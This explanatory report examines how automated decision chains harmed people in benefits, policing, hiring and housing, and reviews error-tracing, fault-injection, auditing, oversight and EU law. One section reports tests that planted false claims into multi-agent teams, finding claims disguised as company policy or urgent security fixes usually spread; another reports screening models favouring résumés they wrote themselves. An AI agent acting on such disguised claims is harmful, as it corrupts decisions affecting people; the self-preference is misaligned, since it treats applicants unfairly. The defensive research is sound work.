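Official inquiries in the Netherlands and Australia have reconstructed how automated checks on benefits harmed large numbers of people. The evidence from policing, hiring and housing is less complete, because much of it comes from lawsuits that were settled or haven't reached trial.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Working parents in the Netherlands can receive a childcare allowance, which the tax authority pays in advance and checks later. From 2013, a model gave applications a risk score, and officials examined the highest-scoring ones by hand. They asked parents for contracts, invoices and proof of payment. If parents couldn't prove they had paid their full share of the costs, the authority could demand the whole year's allowance back.

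The model treated a lack of Dutch citizenship as a sign of risk (Amnesty International, *Xenophobic Machines*, 2021). The Dutch Data Protection Authority concluded in 2020 that the tax authority's use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory, and imposed a fine of €2.75 million in 2021.

The officials who checked the applications didn't know why the model had selected them. They looked for missing evidence, and many honest families had gaps in their paperwork. Parents who went to court usually lost, because the country's highest administrative court upheld the strict recovery rule until October 2019. In its report *Unprecedented Injustice* (2020), a parliamentary committee blamed ministers, officials, lawmakers and judges, and the cabinet resigned a month later.

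The government has since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims. The authority had demanded tens of thousands of euros from many of them, and it refused payment plans to parents it labelled deliberate or grossly negligent offenders.

Suppose a family received €12,000 and had to pay €3,000 itself, but can prove only €2,800 of that. A proportional rule would reclaim about €800, but the strict rule reclaimed all €12,000, or 15 times as much. Now suppose that paperwork mistakes are equally common in two groups, but officials check one group twice as often. Families in that group will face demands for the full amount twice as often.

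Biased selection therefore affected which families suffered, and the recovery rule determined how much. The chain as a whole did much more harm than the risk model alone, since the same model with a proportional rule would still have discriminated but ruined far fewer families. If families had been selected at random, the strict rule would have ruined families from all groups.

However, it is uncertain how much of the harm the model caused. In some of the best-known cases, a fraud team suspected a childminding agency and stopped payments to all the parents who used it. Human decisions, not risk scores, put those families under suspicion.

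Amsterdam later tried to build a fairer model, Smart Check, to select welfare applications for investigation. A 2025 investigation by *MIT Technology Review*, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper *Trouw* found that an early version wrongly flagged migrants more often than Dutch citizens. Developers reduced this gap on past records by reweighting the training data. But in a live pilot on new applications, the model wrongly flagged Dutch citizens and women more often, and the city abandoned it.

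### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme used a fixed rule, not a learned model. It compared tax office records of people's annual income with the income they had reported each fortnight to Centrelink, the welfare agency. When the totals didn't match, the system asked the person to explain. If they didn't respond or couldn't find old payslips, it spread the annual income evenly over the year, calculated a debt and sent a notice.

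Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and receives benefits for the other 13 fortnights. She earns A$26,000 that year, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight. If benefits fall by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$150, the system will calculate that she was overpaid A$425 in each of the 13 fortnights. She will get a bill for A$5,525 although she reported everything correctly and owes nothing.

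Averaging is accurate for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight. It tends to produce false debts for people with seasonal, casual or part-year work, because people usually claim benefits when their income is low. The error is systematic, so running more checks with the same rule would only produce more false debts.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme found that the scheme's use of income averaging was inaccurate and unlawful. It also found that government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging would need new legislation, but officials went ahead without it.

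Before Robodebt, staff could ask employers for payslips and correct mistaken discrepancies. The new system removed most of this work and made recipients disprove the debt, sometimes with records from several years earlier. It also raised the number of cases from about 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week, too many for staff to examine.

People outside the agency found the error. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that the scheme continued despite several inquiries and many tribunal decisions against averaging. A tribunal decision could cancel one person's debt but didn't change the rule for everyone else. The agency generally didn't appeal, which kept these cases out of higher tribunals whose decisions are public. The error lasted until a case reached the Federal Court in 2019 and the government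 conceded that the debt was unlawful.

By then the scheme had raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, an average of up to A$4,300 each, according to figures from the trade publication Mortgage Business. Many of the debts were completely false, as the broadcaster SBS reported. Others may have been partly right by coincidence, but any debt based on averaging alone was unlawful. The commission also heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

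The commission called Robodebt "neither fair nor legal", which Prime Minister Anthony Albanese quoted in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. A court approved a further class-action settlement in June 2026. The government intended the scheme to save money, but it has cost more than A$2.4 billion, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* describes plans to exempt compensation for about 125,000 people from tax and income tests.

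Most of the harm came from one faulty part, the averaging rule. The rest of the chain carried the error forward on a huge scale and removed the stage that had previously corrected it. Any bias by race or sex is unmeasured, but averaging itself disadvantaged people with irregular incomes.

### When a face match leads to an arrest

In 2018 a man stole watches from a shop in Detroit. Police sent a blurry image from the shop's camera to the Michigan State Police, whose software compared it with millions of photographs and suggested an old driving-licence picture of Robert Williams. Detectives put the picture in a photo line-up and showed the line-up to a security contractor, who chose Williams. A magistrate issued a warrant, and in January 2020 officers arrested Williams in front of his family. He spent about 30 hours in custody before prosecutors dropped the case.

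The contractor hadn't seen the theft, only the recording from which police took the image, so her choice added almost no new evidence. The state police had marked the match as an investigative lead, not grounds for arrest, but the warning made no difference at the later stages.

Even an eyewitness confirms a facial recognition match less strongly than one might expect. Suppose half of the matches that police pursue are right, and witnesses pick the right person 60% of the time. If they pick an ordinary innocent person 10% of the time, a pick raises the probability of guilt from 50% to 86%. But the software selected this person because he looks like the offender. If witnesses pick innocent lookalikes 40% of the time, the probability rises only to 60%. A magistrate who treats the match and the witness as independent evidence will be far too confident.

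Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff for a carjacking in 2023, when she was eight months pregnant. A face search on a recording had returned an old police photograph of her, and the victim then picked her from a line-up. Nobody had checked whether the woman in the recording was visibly pregnant.

Face-recognition searches can introduce group bias. In 2019 the US standards agency NIST tested 189 algorithms and found that false matches in one-to-one comparisons were often 10 to 100 times more common for Black and East Asian faces than for white faces. The differences varied greatly between algorithms, and some of the most accurate ones showed no detectable difference in searches of large databases. Police databases can add bias if they contain more photographs of people from heavily policed groups.

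The number of people harmed by false face recognition matches is unknown. In January 2025, the *Washington Post* counted at least eight people wrongfully arrested in the United States after a false match, most of them Black. It also found that 15 police departments had arrested people based on a match without independent evidence. Defendants often don't learn that police used face recognition, so the true count could be much higher.

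Williams received $300,000 in a 2024 settlement. Detroit police also agreed not to arrest anyone based on a face match alone, or on a line-up that follows directly from one. They agreed to review earlier cases in which they had used a match to get a warrant. No court ruled on whether the software was unlawfully biased.

The chain caused much of the harm in these cases. A false match would have done Williams little harm if a detective had first checked where he was on the day of the theft. Instead, the match was treated as stronger evidence at each stage, first as a lead, then as an identification, then as grounds for a warrant, without anyone checking it against anything new.

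### Patrols that follow their own records

Police in several countries began using software in the early 2010s to predict where crimes would occur. One widely used American product, PredPol, learned from the type, place and time of recorded crimes. This could create a feedback loop in which patrols find crimes where they go, the records of those crimes enter the model, and its predictions lead police to send more patrols to the same places.

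*To Predict and Serve?* (Lum and Isaac, 2016) applied PredPol's published algorithm to police records of drug crime in Oakland, California, and compared its predictions with estimates of drug use based on a national health survey. The estimates suggested that drug use was spread fairly evenly over the city, but the police records came mainly from poorer neighbourhoods with many Black and Hispanic residents. The algorithm would have exposed Black people to targeted policing at about twice the rate of white people. In a simulation where the extra patrols found 20% more crime, the predictions became even more concentrated.

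*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2018), by Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, analysed the loop mathematically. Suppose a single patrol chooses each day between areas A and B in proportion to their shares of past records. If x is A's share, and a patrol finds a crime with probability p in A and q in B, then A's expected share of new records is

px / [px + q(1 − x)].

Suppose p is 0.10 and q is 0.08. If patrols first visit both areas equally often, A produces 56% of the new records. That raises x, so A receives more visits, and in the long run almost all patrols go there. Crime is only 25% more common in A, which would justify sending 56% of patrols there.

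If p and q are equal, the formula gives x again. An area that starts with 60% of the records is expected to produce 60% of the new ones, even though both areas have the same amount of crime. The new data will seem to confirm the original imbalance.

Ensign and colleagues proposed a correction that gives less weight to crimes found in areas that police visit more often. In the example, A's share of the patrols would then settle at 56%. Crimes that residents report also weaken the loop, because people can report a burglary whether or not police are patrolling nearby. But residents of some areas are less willing to call the police, so these reports are also biased.

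The loop is weaker if the software uses mostly reported crimes. PredPol's makers objected that their product didn't predict drug offences, which Lum and Isaac had chosen because police usually find them by looking for them. Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), two of whom had helped found PredPol, analysed a randomised trial in Los Angeles in which patrols followed either the algorithm or human analysts. The racial make-up of arrests didn't differ significantly between the two.

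That result is evidence that the software was no more biased than the analysts it replaced. It can't rule out a feedback loop, because the software and the analysts used police records from the same areas, so a loop would have affected both. Nobody has measured how much harm such a loop has caused in a real city.

Several American police forces have since given up these systems. Los Angeles stopped using PredPol in 2020, and Santa Cruz, where the company began, banned predictive policing the same year. In 2023 *The Markup* examined 23,631 of the software's predictions for Plainfield, New Jersey, and found that fewer than 1 in 200 matched a reported crime. The company, by then called Geolitica, closed at the end of that year.

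Predictive policing continues in other forms. Amnesty International UK found in 2025 that almost three-quarters of British police forces had used it. Since February 2025, the European Union has banned using only profiling or personality traits to predict that a person will commit a crime, but the ban doesn't cover predictions about places.

Bias enters this chain through the crime records, before any model runs. A model without a feedback loop could still pass that bias on to the next day's patrols. The loop could also make a small difference grow. The theory and the simulations demonstrate this effect, but field evidence does not.

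### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs through the software company Workday's hiring platform and that every employer rejected him. Some rejections came within hours, as Dayton's BIN 1340 (2026) reported in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action*. Mobley sued Workday in 2023, and other applicants later joined the case.

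An employer using the platform writes a job advertisement and chooses which AI features to turn on. One of them, Candidate Skills Match, extracts skills from the advertisement and the application and compares the two sets. The employer sees a label such as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low" (US District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification*, 2025). A recruiter can use or ignore the label.

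The applicants allege that bias enters when the tools learn from employers' existing staff, which Workday disputes. They also argue that a model can infer a protected characteristic from other facts. Mobley's résumé lists Morehouse College, a historically Black institution, and a gap for medical leave could suggest a disability. The complaint mentions a connection to pymetrics, the vendor whose repeated rejections Bommasani and colleagues measured. Workday says its connector only gives employers access to other companies' AI.

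A label could influence outcomes even if no computer rejected anyone. Suppose 50% of younger applicants and 40% of older ones get a "strong" label, and recruiters interview 60% of "strong" applicants and 10% of the others. They will interview 35% of the younger applicants and 30% of the older ones. The older-to-younger ratio is 0.80 for the labels and 0.86 for the interviews, so recruiters reduce the difference without removing it. If they ignored the labels, the difference would disappear. Workday's responsibility therefore depends partly on what recruiters did, and the company argues that this requires a separate inquiry for each job.

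So far, the court has mostly decided who may sue and for what. In July 2024 it allowed the applicants to argue that Workday acted as the employers' agent. A company that sells a spreadsheet is not responsible if an employer uses it to filter out everyone over 40, but Workday's tools allegedly took part in the decision. *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer's Own Settings* (Strydom, 2026) explains that the claim covers Workday's own AI, not criteria that an employer chose.

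In May 2025 the court allowed applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim. At that stage they only had to plausibly allege a common policy, not prove that it discriminated. Workday told the court that employers had rejected about 1.1 billion applications through its system in the relevant period, according to Labor and Employment Law Insights, so the number of claims could be very large.

In March 2026 the court held that federal age-discrimination law protects job applicants as well as employees, HR Dive reported. In June it allowed claims under California law because Workday allegedly runs its tools from that state, but dismissed one applicant's new claim of bias against Asian Americans, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*. The court had earlier rejected the claim that Workday discriminated on purpose.

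On November 10, 2026, Workday asked the court to break up the age-discrimination group, which more than 15,000 people had joined, and to refuse class actions over race, sex, age and disability. A hearing is due on March 9, 2027. Workday argues that there is no evidence its AI scored most of those 15,000 people, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026).

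Nobody has yet proved that the tools discriminate, and the evidence that could settle the question is hard to obtain. The court refused to make Workday hand over employers' applicant data, because the company isn't free to access it. Workday's bias tests of Candidate Skills Match are also confidential, because its lawyers used them to give legal advice. The data the applicants received contain no ages, so their expert didn't analyse age.

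With so many applicants, long runs of rejection like Mobley's 100 would occur even if the tools were fair. In 2024 employers made about 27 million offers on 356 million applications through Workday, or 7.6 offers per 100 applications. If every application had the same independent chance of an offer, about one in 2,700 people who applied 100 times would get none. The real share is probably higher, because chances differ greatly between people and jobs, and someone who gets an early offer usually stops applying.

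Workday makes a weak statistical argument of its own. It points out that the applicants' statements describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, at 112 employers that had turned on a disputed feature and at nearly 500 that hadn't. Most applications fail at any employer, so statements from rejected people can't show whether the feature changed an applicant's chances. A better test would compare the progress of older and younger applicants before and after employers turned the feature on. The employers, who are not defendants, have the data for that test.

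It is therefore too early to say whether there was any harm here or, if there was, whether the chain caused it. Government agencies are also less likely to investigate than when the case began. An executive order of April 2025 directed them to stop using disparate impact in their enforcement, as Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reported.

### When models read what models wrote

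Many applicants now use a language model to write their applications, and some employers use one to read them. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025), by Jiannan Xu, Gujie Li and Jane Yi Jiang, tested whether models prefer their own writing. The researchers took more than 2,000 human-written résumés, had models write versions based on the same qualifications, and asked models to choose between them. Most of the models strongly favoured their own versions over the human ones, even after the researchers controlled for differences in quality.

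They then simulated hiring in 24 occupations. Applicants who wrote their résumés with the employer's model were 23–60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified applicants who wrote their own. Simple measures, such as telling the model to ignore who wrote the text, reduced this preference by more than half.

The writing model may describe the applicant accurately, and the screening model may work well on résumés written by people. But when the two are combined, some applicants gain an advantage from their choice of writing software, which has nothing to do with the job. Testing either model alone wouldn't reveal this problem.

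Disparate impact is plausible, but this is an inference. Suppose 16% of applicants who use the matching model reach the shortlist, compared with 10% of the others. If 70% of younger applicants and 30% of older ones use it, their shortlist rates are 14.2% and 11.8%, a ratio of 0.83. Even with the largest advantage in the simulation, the ratio would therefore stay just above the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8, although a second biased stage could push the ratio for the whole process below it.

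Written applications can also lose their value as evidence. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied cover letters on a freelancing website. Before language models, employers valued letters tailored to the job, and the effort workers put into them was a sign of ability. Galdin and Silbert estimate that if letters carried no such information, employers would hire the ablest fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Employers on the site made the choices themselves, so this kind of harm can occur without a screening model.

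Help with writing can also remove an unfair obstacle. In a 2023 experiment with nearly half a million job seekers on an online labour market, van Inwegen, Munyikwa and Horton offered some of them an algorithm that corrected spelling and grammar in their résumés. Those offered it were 8% more likely to get hired, and employers were no less satisfied with them. The algorithm did not write the whole text, which may explain why it didn't make the résumés less informative.

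### Screening that found people whom recruiters overlooked

An unfair algorithm may still be fairer than the person it replaces. Cowgill's *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* describes an experiment at a technology company where a model and human screeners each selected software engineers for interviews. The model's candidates were 14% more likely to pass the interviews and receive an offer. The model also selected more people without the usual advantages, such as a degree from an elite university or an employee referral.

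The model was trained on the company's past decisions but did not simply copy the screeners' biases. Cowgill explains that this was because the screeners were inconsistent. They sometimes interviewed unusual candidates, and the model learned from the records of those interviews that such candidates often did well. The interviews, a later stage in the process, had corrected some of the errors made in screening. If the screeners had rejected every unusual candidate, the model would have had no such records to learn from.

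*Hiring as Exploration* (2020), by Danielle Li, Lindsey Raymond and Peter Bergman, used this idea deliberately. Its algorithm gave extra credit to kinds of applicants the employer knew little about, then learned from their interviews. In a simulation with a large company's records, the share of Black and Hispanic applicants among those selected was more than twice as high as when recruiters chose, and a larger share of the people selected would have been hired. A conventional model trained on the same records also chose better candidates than recruiters did, but it selected fewer Black and Hispanic applicants than they did.

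In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) studied a working chain by randomly assigning about 70,000 applicants for customer-service jobs, mostly in the Philippines, to an interview with a human recruiter or an AI voice agent. Human recruiters made all the final decisions from the recordings and test scores. Applicants interviewed by the AI were 12% more likely to receive an offer and 17% more likely to remain in the job after a month. They also reported gender discrimination by the interviewer about half as often. The AI covered more of the relevant topics, so in this chain the handoff gave recruiters better information.

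### A tenant score that left out the voucher

In 2021 Mary Louis, a Black woman in Massachusetts, applied for a flat. She had a housing voucher, a public subsidy that pays much of a tenant's rent directly to the landlord. The screening company SafeRent combined her credit history and other records into a score, and the landlord's management company rejected her because of it. Louis offered references showing she had paid rent on time for many years. The management company replied that it didn't accept appeals and couldn't override the result.

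Louis and others alleged in their lawsuit that the score ignored vouchers. Suppose the rent is $1,500 and a voucher covers $1,100. The tenant pays only $400 a month, but her score is the same as if she had to pay the full amount. Her old credit-card debts may also be a poor predictor of whether she will pay the rent. The applicants argued that the score had a disparate impact on Black and Hispanic people, who have lower credit scores on average and are more likely to use vouchers.

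SafeRent replied that landlords, not the company, made the decisions. In 2023 a federal judge let the main discrimination claims against the company continue. SafeRent then settled for about $2.3 million without admitting wrongdoing, and the court approved the agreement in November 2024. The settlement covered more than 400 voucher holders in Massachusetts. No court decided whether the score was discriminatory, and SafeRent never had to publish how the score worked.

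If the applicants were right, the original error was leaving the voucher out of the calculation. The error was hard to correct after the handoff because a landlord who saw only a score and a recommendation to decline couldn't tell that the voucher was missing. Under the settlement, for five years SafeRent may not give landlords a score for applicants with vouchers unless independent fair-housing experts have validated it. Landlords can still see the background records but have to judge them themselves.

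Whether this makes housing fairer depends on how landlords judge applicants. Evidence from mortgages suggests that personal judgement can be less fair than algorithms. In a 2019 working paper, *Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era*, Bartlett, Morse and colleagues found that lenders charged Black and Hispanic borrowers more interest than others on loans with the same credit risk. Online lenders that relied on algorithms did this too, but their extra charge was about 40% smaller than that of lenders who met borrowers in person. Online lenders also showed no discrimination in approving loans, perhaps because setting prices by formula leaves fewer opportunities to treat similar borrowers differently.

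## Tracing and containing errors and bias

A landlord reading a tenant score and an insurer's reviewer reading a clinical note both see a conclusion without the evidence behind it. One remedy is to record each claim as it moves through the chain.

### Recording where claims come from

Xie and colleagues built a layer of software that sits between agents and checks every message before delivering it:

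1. A language model splits the message into separate claims.
2. A smaller model compares each claim with those the layer has already confirmed, and marks it as supported, contradicted or uncertain.
3. Supported claims go through. Contradicted claims go back to the sender with the conflicting evidence. In fast mode, uncertain claims go through with a warning label. In balanced mode, the layer checks uncertain claims from agents that combine work or make decisions. In strict mode, it checks them all against outside evidence.
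4. The layer stores each claim's source, time and links to other claims. If a sender keeps repeating a contradicted claim, the layer eventually removes it.

The researchers planted a false claim in teams built with three software frameworks. The table shows average results, including the number of tokens used. Tokens are the word fragments by which AI companies usually bill.

| Defence | Error kept out of the result | Usable result without the error | Tokens | Seconds |
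|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Agents review their own messages | 32% | 32% | 12,749 | 92 |
| Fast mode | 89% | 88% | 21,227 | 150 |
| Balanced mode | 93% | 91% | 30,844 | 180 |
| Strict mode | 94% | 93% | 57,610 | 218 |

In a separate test with no defence, the system kept the error out in only 2.2% of runs. With the layer, it did so in at least 58% of runs for every combination of mode, framework and attack. When the researchers removed the layer's ability to block messages but kept its checks, the success rate fell to 3.1%. A rival method that checked whole messages kept the error out in 79% of runs, but mostly by stopping the work, since only 11% of runs produced a usable result.

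These figures describe protection against sabotage better than against ordinary mistakes. Without a defence, plainly worded false claims reached the final result in at most 12% of runs for every combination of task and framework except one. Claims disguised as company policy or an urgent security fix usually succeeded, and the layer helped mainly by stopping those.

The layer also depends on its list of confirmed claims. In a test against human labels, one in five claims that the small model marked as supported was unsupported. Once a false claim is on the list, the layer treats true claims that contradict it as errors.

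In the clinic example, the layer can't detect the missing sentence about physiotherapy because there is no claim to check. The layer could help if the note-writing model turned the gap into a claim such as "no previous treatment". Strict mode would mark that claim as uncertain and look for evidence, but it would find the mistake only if it could search the recording.

### Finding the stage at fault

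Failure attribution means identifying which agent caused a chain to fail, and at which step. Researchers don't agree on what counts as the cause. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the run succeed. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the point at which failure became inevitable, and attributes the failure to a later agent if that agent had the job of catching the mistake and missed it. For the missing physiotherapy sentence, the first definition points to the speech recogniser and the second may point to the doctor who signed the note.

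Experts also disagree about which agent and which step caused a failure. When Chen and colleagues had experts label failures independently, agreement was 0.72 on the agent and 0.64 on the step, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) therefore allows a failure to have several plausible causes.

Deng and colleagues' method first maps which earlier results each step used. It then marks suspicious steps, traces where their errors came from and where they went, and assesses whether correcting each one would have made the run succeed. In one failure, an agent retrieved a table of films, a second agent compared two rankings, and the team reported five films in common instead of six. The table contained the missing film, so the method attributed the error to the comparison rather than the retrieval.

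*RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a much simpler model. The model learns from labelled failures which words and text fragments distinguish the faulty step from the others in the same run. It takes about 9 milliseconds on an ordinary processor, while Deng and colleagues' method makes about nine calls to a language model.

Many of these tests use the Who&When dataset, which contains 184 failures that arose without planted errors. Its 2026 successor, *Who&When Pro*, has 12,326 failed runs. Each was made by replaying the start of a successful run exactly and then planting one error, so the point where each failure began is known. The table gives recent results.

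| Failures | Tested by | Right agent | Exact step |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| 184 natural | Deng and colleagues | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| 300 planted | Deng and colleagues | 85.4% | 80.3% |
| 6,257 planted | Duan and colleagues | 85.1% | 88.5% |
| 218 natural, from a harder collection | Duan and colleagues | – | 27.1% |
| 220 natural, from the same collection | Chen and colleagues | 66.7% | 33.3% |

Planted errors are much easier to find. Duan and colleagues' model still found 87% of them when the researchers hid the content words, which suggests that planted errors differ from the surrounding text in form as well as meaning. The model also transfers poorly to frameworks absent from its training data, where it found the exact step where the error occurred in 49.0% of runs. Always blaming the last step would have been right in 49.4%.

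Faults are also hard to locate in long runs. In natural failures with 33 to 130 steps, Deng and colleagues found the exact step only 17.2% of the time. A short list of candidates may be more useful than a single answer. On a separate set of 126 natural failures, Duan and colleagues' first choice was right 37% of the time, but their top three included the fault 78% of the time.

More complete records make failures easier to trace. Chen and colleagues found that an attribution agent identified the faulty step in 17% of failures when it had only the agents' outputs, and in 30% when it also had their inputs and a description of the system. Letting it rerun the chain from a suspected step raised this to 33%. In these tests, the agent knew the correct answer to each task. Without that answer, the success rate with rerunning fell to about 28%. An insurer investigating a complaint would usually not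 know the correct answer. Storing every input also means keeping more copies of patients' records.

At these levels of accuracy, engineers can use attribution to decide which stage to inspect first, but it is weak evidence against a particular supplier in a particular case. Still, when Deng and colleagues used their diagnoses to revise an agent's written instructions for spreadsheet work, accuracy on new tasks rose by an average of 9 percentage points more than with the original diagnoses. All these methods start from a run already known to have failed, so they can't help with a wrong denial that nobody reports.

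### Planting faults on purpose

An operator can also test a chain by fault injection, which means running it normally, running it again with a deliberate fault, and comparing the results. This helps because many faults in communication between agents are too rare or too dangerous to wait for in live use, as *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) points out.

*MAS-FIRE* (Jia, Deng and colleagues, 2026) defines 15 types of fault, from invented facts and forgotten information to vague instructions and endless message loops. The researchers insert the faults by changing an agent's instructions, rewriting its replies, or repeating and redirecting its messages. In one example, a customer asks for a silk scarf and they change the order to wool socks. A weak team of agents finds no socks and buys a wool scarf. A better team has a verifier that rereads the customer's request and restores the original order.

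Designs that send work back for checking survived more than 40% of the faults that made straight chains collapse. *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* also found that the effect of introducing faulty agents depended on the team's structure. Performance fell by 5.5% in teams where one agent directed two others that could talk to each other, and by 10.5% and 23.7% in two other structures. Letting agents challenge one another and adding an inspector recovered 96.4% of the errors in the best case.

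A clinic could delete the physiotherapy sentence from 100 transcripts and count how many requests the later stages wrongly deny. Doing this for each group of patients would also show whether doctors correct the notes of some groups more often than others.

Each test needs at least one extra run of the chain, and someone has to interpret how the results differ. The tool in *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) records matching traces of the normal and faulty runs, but users still have to read them. Fault injection also covers only the faults testers think of. For example, inserting invented facts into the chain would not have revealed that a tenant score ignored housing vouchers.

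### A worked audit of the clinic

To find group bias, an auditor has to follow people through the whole chain and measure what happens at each handoff. The auditor needs to compare the results with correct answers established outside the chain. In the clinic, doctors could establish these by listening to the recordings, checking patients' earlier records, and deciding who meets the insurer's criteria.

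Suppose the auditor finds 100 qualified patients in each of two groups. Accents like group A's were common in the speech recogniser's training data, while accents like group B's were rare. The auditor counts how many patients are still on course for a scan after each stage. The last column shows group B's success rate at that stage divided by group A's.

| Qualified patients still on course | Group A | Group B | Ratio at this stage |
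|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Doctor records the visit | 100 | 100 | – |
| Transcript mentions physiotherapy | 96 | 86 | 0.90 |
| Signed note mentions it | 94 | 83 | 0.99 |
| Clinic sends the request | 92 | 75 | 0.92 |
| Insurer approves the scan | 90 | 70 | 0.95 |

Every stage would pass a four-fifths test, but the whole chain would fail, because 70/90 is 0.78. Group B loses 20 more patients than group A. Ten of those 20 are lost at the transcript, one at the note, six before the clinic sends a request, and three at the insurer. An audit of the insurer's model alone would find approval rates of 98% and 93% and miss most of the gap.

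The six patients lost before a request was made are easy to overlook because no model rejected them. Some may have given up and others gone elsewhere, so the auditor should call a sample of them to ask what happened.

The auditor also needs results for both the whole chain and each stage. Suppose only 10% of each group reaches a stage, which then accepts 90% of those from one group and 50% of those from the other. The whole-chain acceptance rates are 9% and 5%, so a 40-point gap at that stage appears as a 4-point gap overall. Dwork and colleagues suggest that the whole-chain rate can be enough when one decision quickly follows another, as with résumé screening and interviews. When a promotion comes long after hiring, the people hired may care more about the promotion rate among those hired.

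Next, the auditor checks whether the system still distinguishes patients who qualify from those who don't, using 100 unqualified patients from each group. Suppose the insurer approves 8 of them in group A and 7 in group B. The clinic then installs a new note-writing model, and approvals of qualified patients rise to 97 in group A and 95 in group B, nearly closing the gap. But if approvals of unqualified patients have also risen, to 85 and 84, the new model is probably adding physiotherapy to almost every note.

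The auditor can also change a demographic detail and leave the rest of the case unchanged. Suppose the clinic changes the patient's sex in 100 notes, reruns the later stages, and finds that 9 recommendations change. It should also run the original notes twice. If 3 recommendations change without any edit, about a third of the 9 may be random. Editing notes can't reveal a faulty sensor or test the speech recogniser. Testing the recogniser would require speakers with different accents to read the same script aloud.

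Small samples limit what such an audit can show. With 100 qualified patients per group, the 20-point gap has a margin of error of about 11 points, and the insurer's own gap could be due to chance. The audit also takes 100 hours if a doctor needs 15 minutes for each of the 400 cases.

A lender could use the same procedure, but it never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. It could approve a small random sample of applicants just below its cut-off and track whether they repay, though some of these loans would go bad.

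Researchers have tested parts of this procedure. The audit of the chest X-ray agent measured bias at each stage, but it used test questions, so no patients could drop out. Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (*Ablation Study of a Fairness Auditing Agentic System for Bias Mitigation*, 2026) had AI agents recommend which groups and fairness measures to examine in models that detect bowel cancer in younger adults. Giving the agents access to medical literature brought their description of known disparities closer to an expert's. It made less difference to their choice of fairness measures, except with the smallest model. The study scored only how similar the agents' text was to the expert's, and the agents didn't audit a model.

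### Designing human oversight

The most direct evidence supports asking reviewers to decide before they see the AI's answer. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this and two other ways of making people think before they accept advice. Participants in these three conditions followed wrong advice less often than people who received only recommendations with explanations, but they liked the more demanding designs less.

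Deciding before seeing an AI's answer can make people too reluctant to change their minds. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI tool. Those who recorded a provisional answer first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong, and were less likely to ask a colleague when they disagreed with it. The extra step didn't lengthen the task. The insurer's reviewer would also need evidence from outside the chain, such as the relevant part of the recording.

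A system could also show the reviewer where its stages disagreed, not just the final answer. Experiments support giving AI agents a way to object, but they don't show how people respond when they see a disagreement. The closest test with people is the trial that put a warning beside ChatGPT's advice. Reviewers could learn to ignore warnings if they see too many.

Random deep checks, in which someone traces a finished case back to the original evidence, have a firm basis in statistics. If 1% of decisions are wrong, 299 checks have a 95% chance of finding at least one error. But a random sample can miss harm to a small group. If a group makes up 10% of patients, 300 checks will include about 30 of them, and even if 5% of decisions about the group are wrong, those 30 checks have a 21% chance of finding no errors. Checking 150 patients from the group would almost certainly find at least one.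 The effect of such checks on harm in practice is less clear, because it depends on whether anyone repairs the stage at fault.

Appeals can find mistakes that random checks miss, but few people use them, as in Medicare Advantage. A useful appeal would be available before the patient has to pay for treatment and go to someone who can look at evidence from outside the chain. Its outcome should also affect other cases, unlike the tribunal decisions on Robodebt.

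Giving one person or office responsibility for the whole chain is a reasonable response to suppliers who each defend only their own part. This approach hasn't been tested in a controlled study, and Robodebt, where a single government owned the entire process, shows that it isn't enough. Whoever is responsible also needs records from every stage, the power to stop the system, and someone outside the organisation who can force it to act.

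### What the law covers

Most rules apply to a single tool or to the final decision, and only a few cover errors that pass from one organisation to another. The European Union's AI Act comes closest to covering a chain. It classifies systems by purpose, and the uses it treats as high-risk include hiring, credit scoring and decisions about public benefits. Providers of high-risk systems must have written agreements with their component suppliers, setting out the information and technical access the providers need. They must also monitor their systems after sale, including interactions with other AI systems where relevant. A company that puts its own name on a high-risk system, or substantially changes it, takes on the provider's duties.

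The Act also has a gap that matters for chains, because a system that performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task can fall outside the high-risk category unless it profiles people. A transcription tool might qualify for that exception even if every later decision depends on its output.

Much of this is not yet in force. The Act's bans have applied since February 2025, and its duties for makers of general-purpose models since August 2025. The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but in May 2026 EU lawmakers agreed to postpone them to December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

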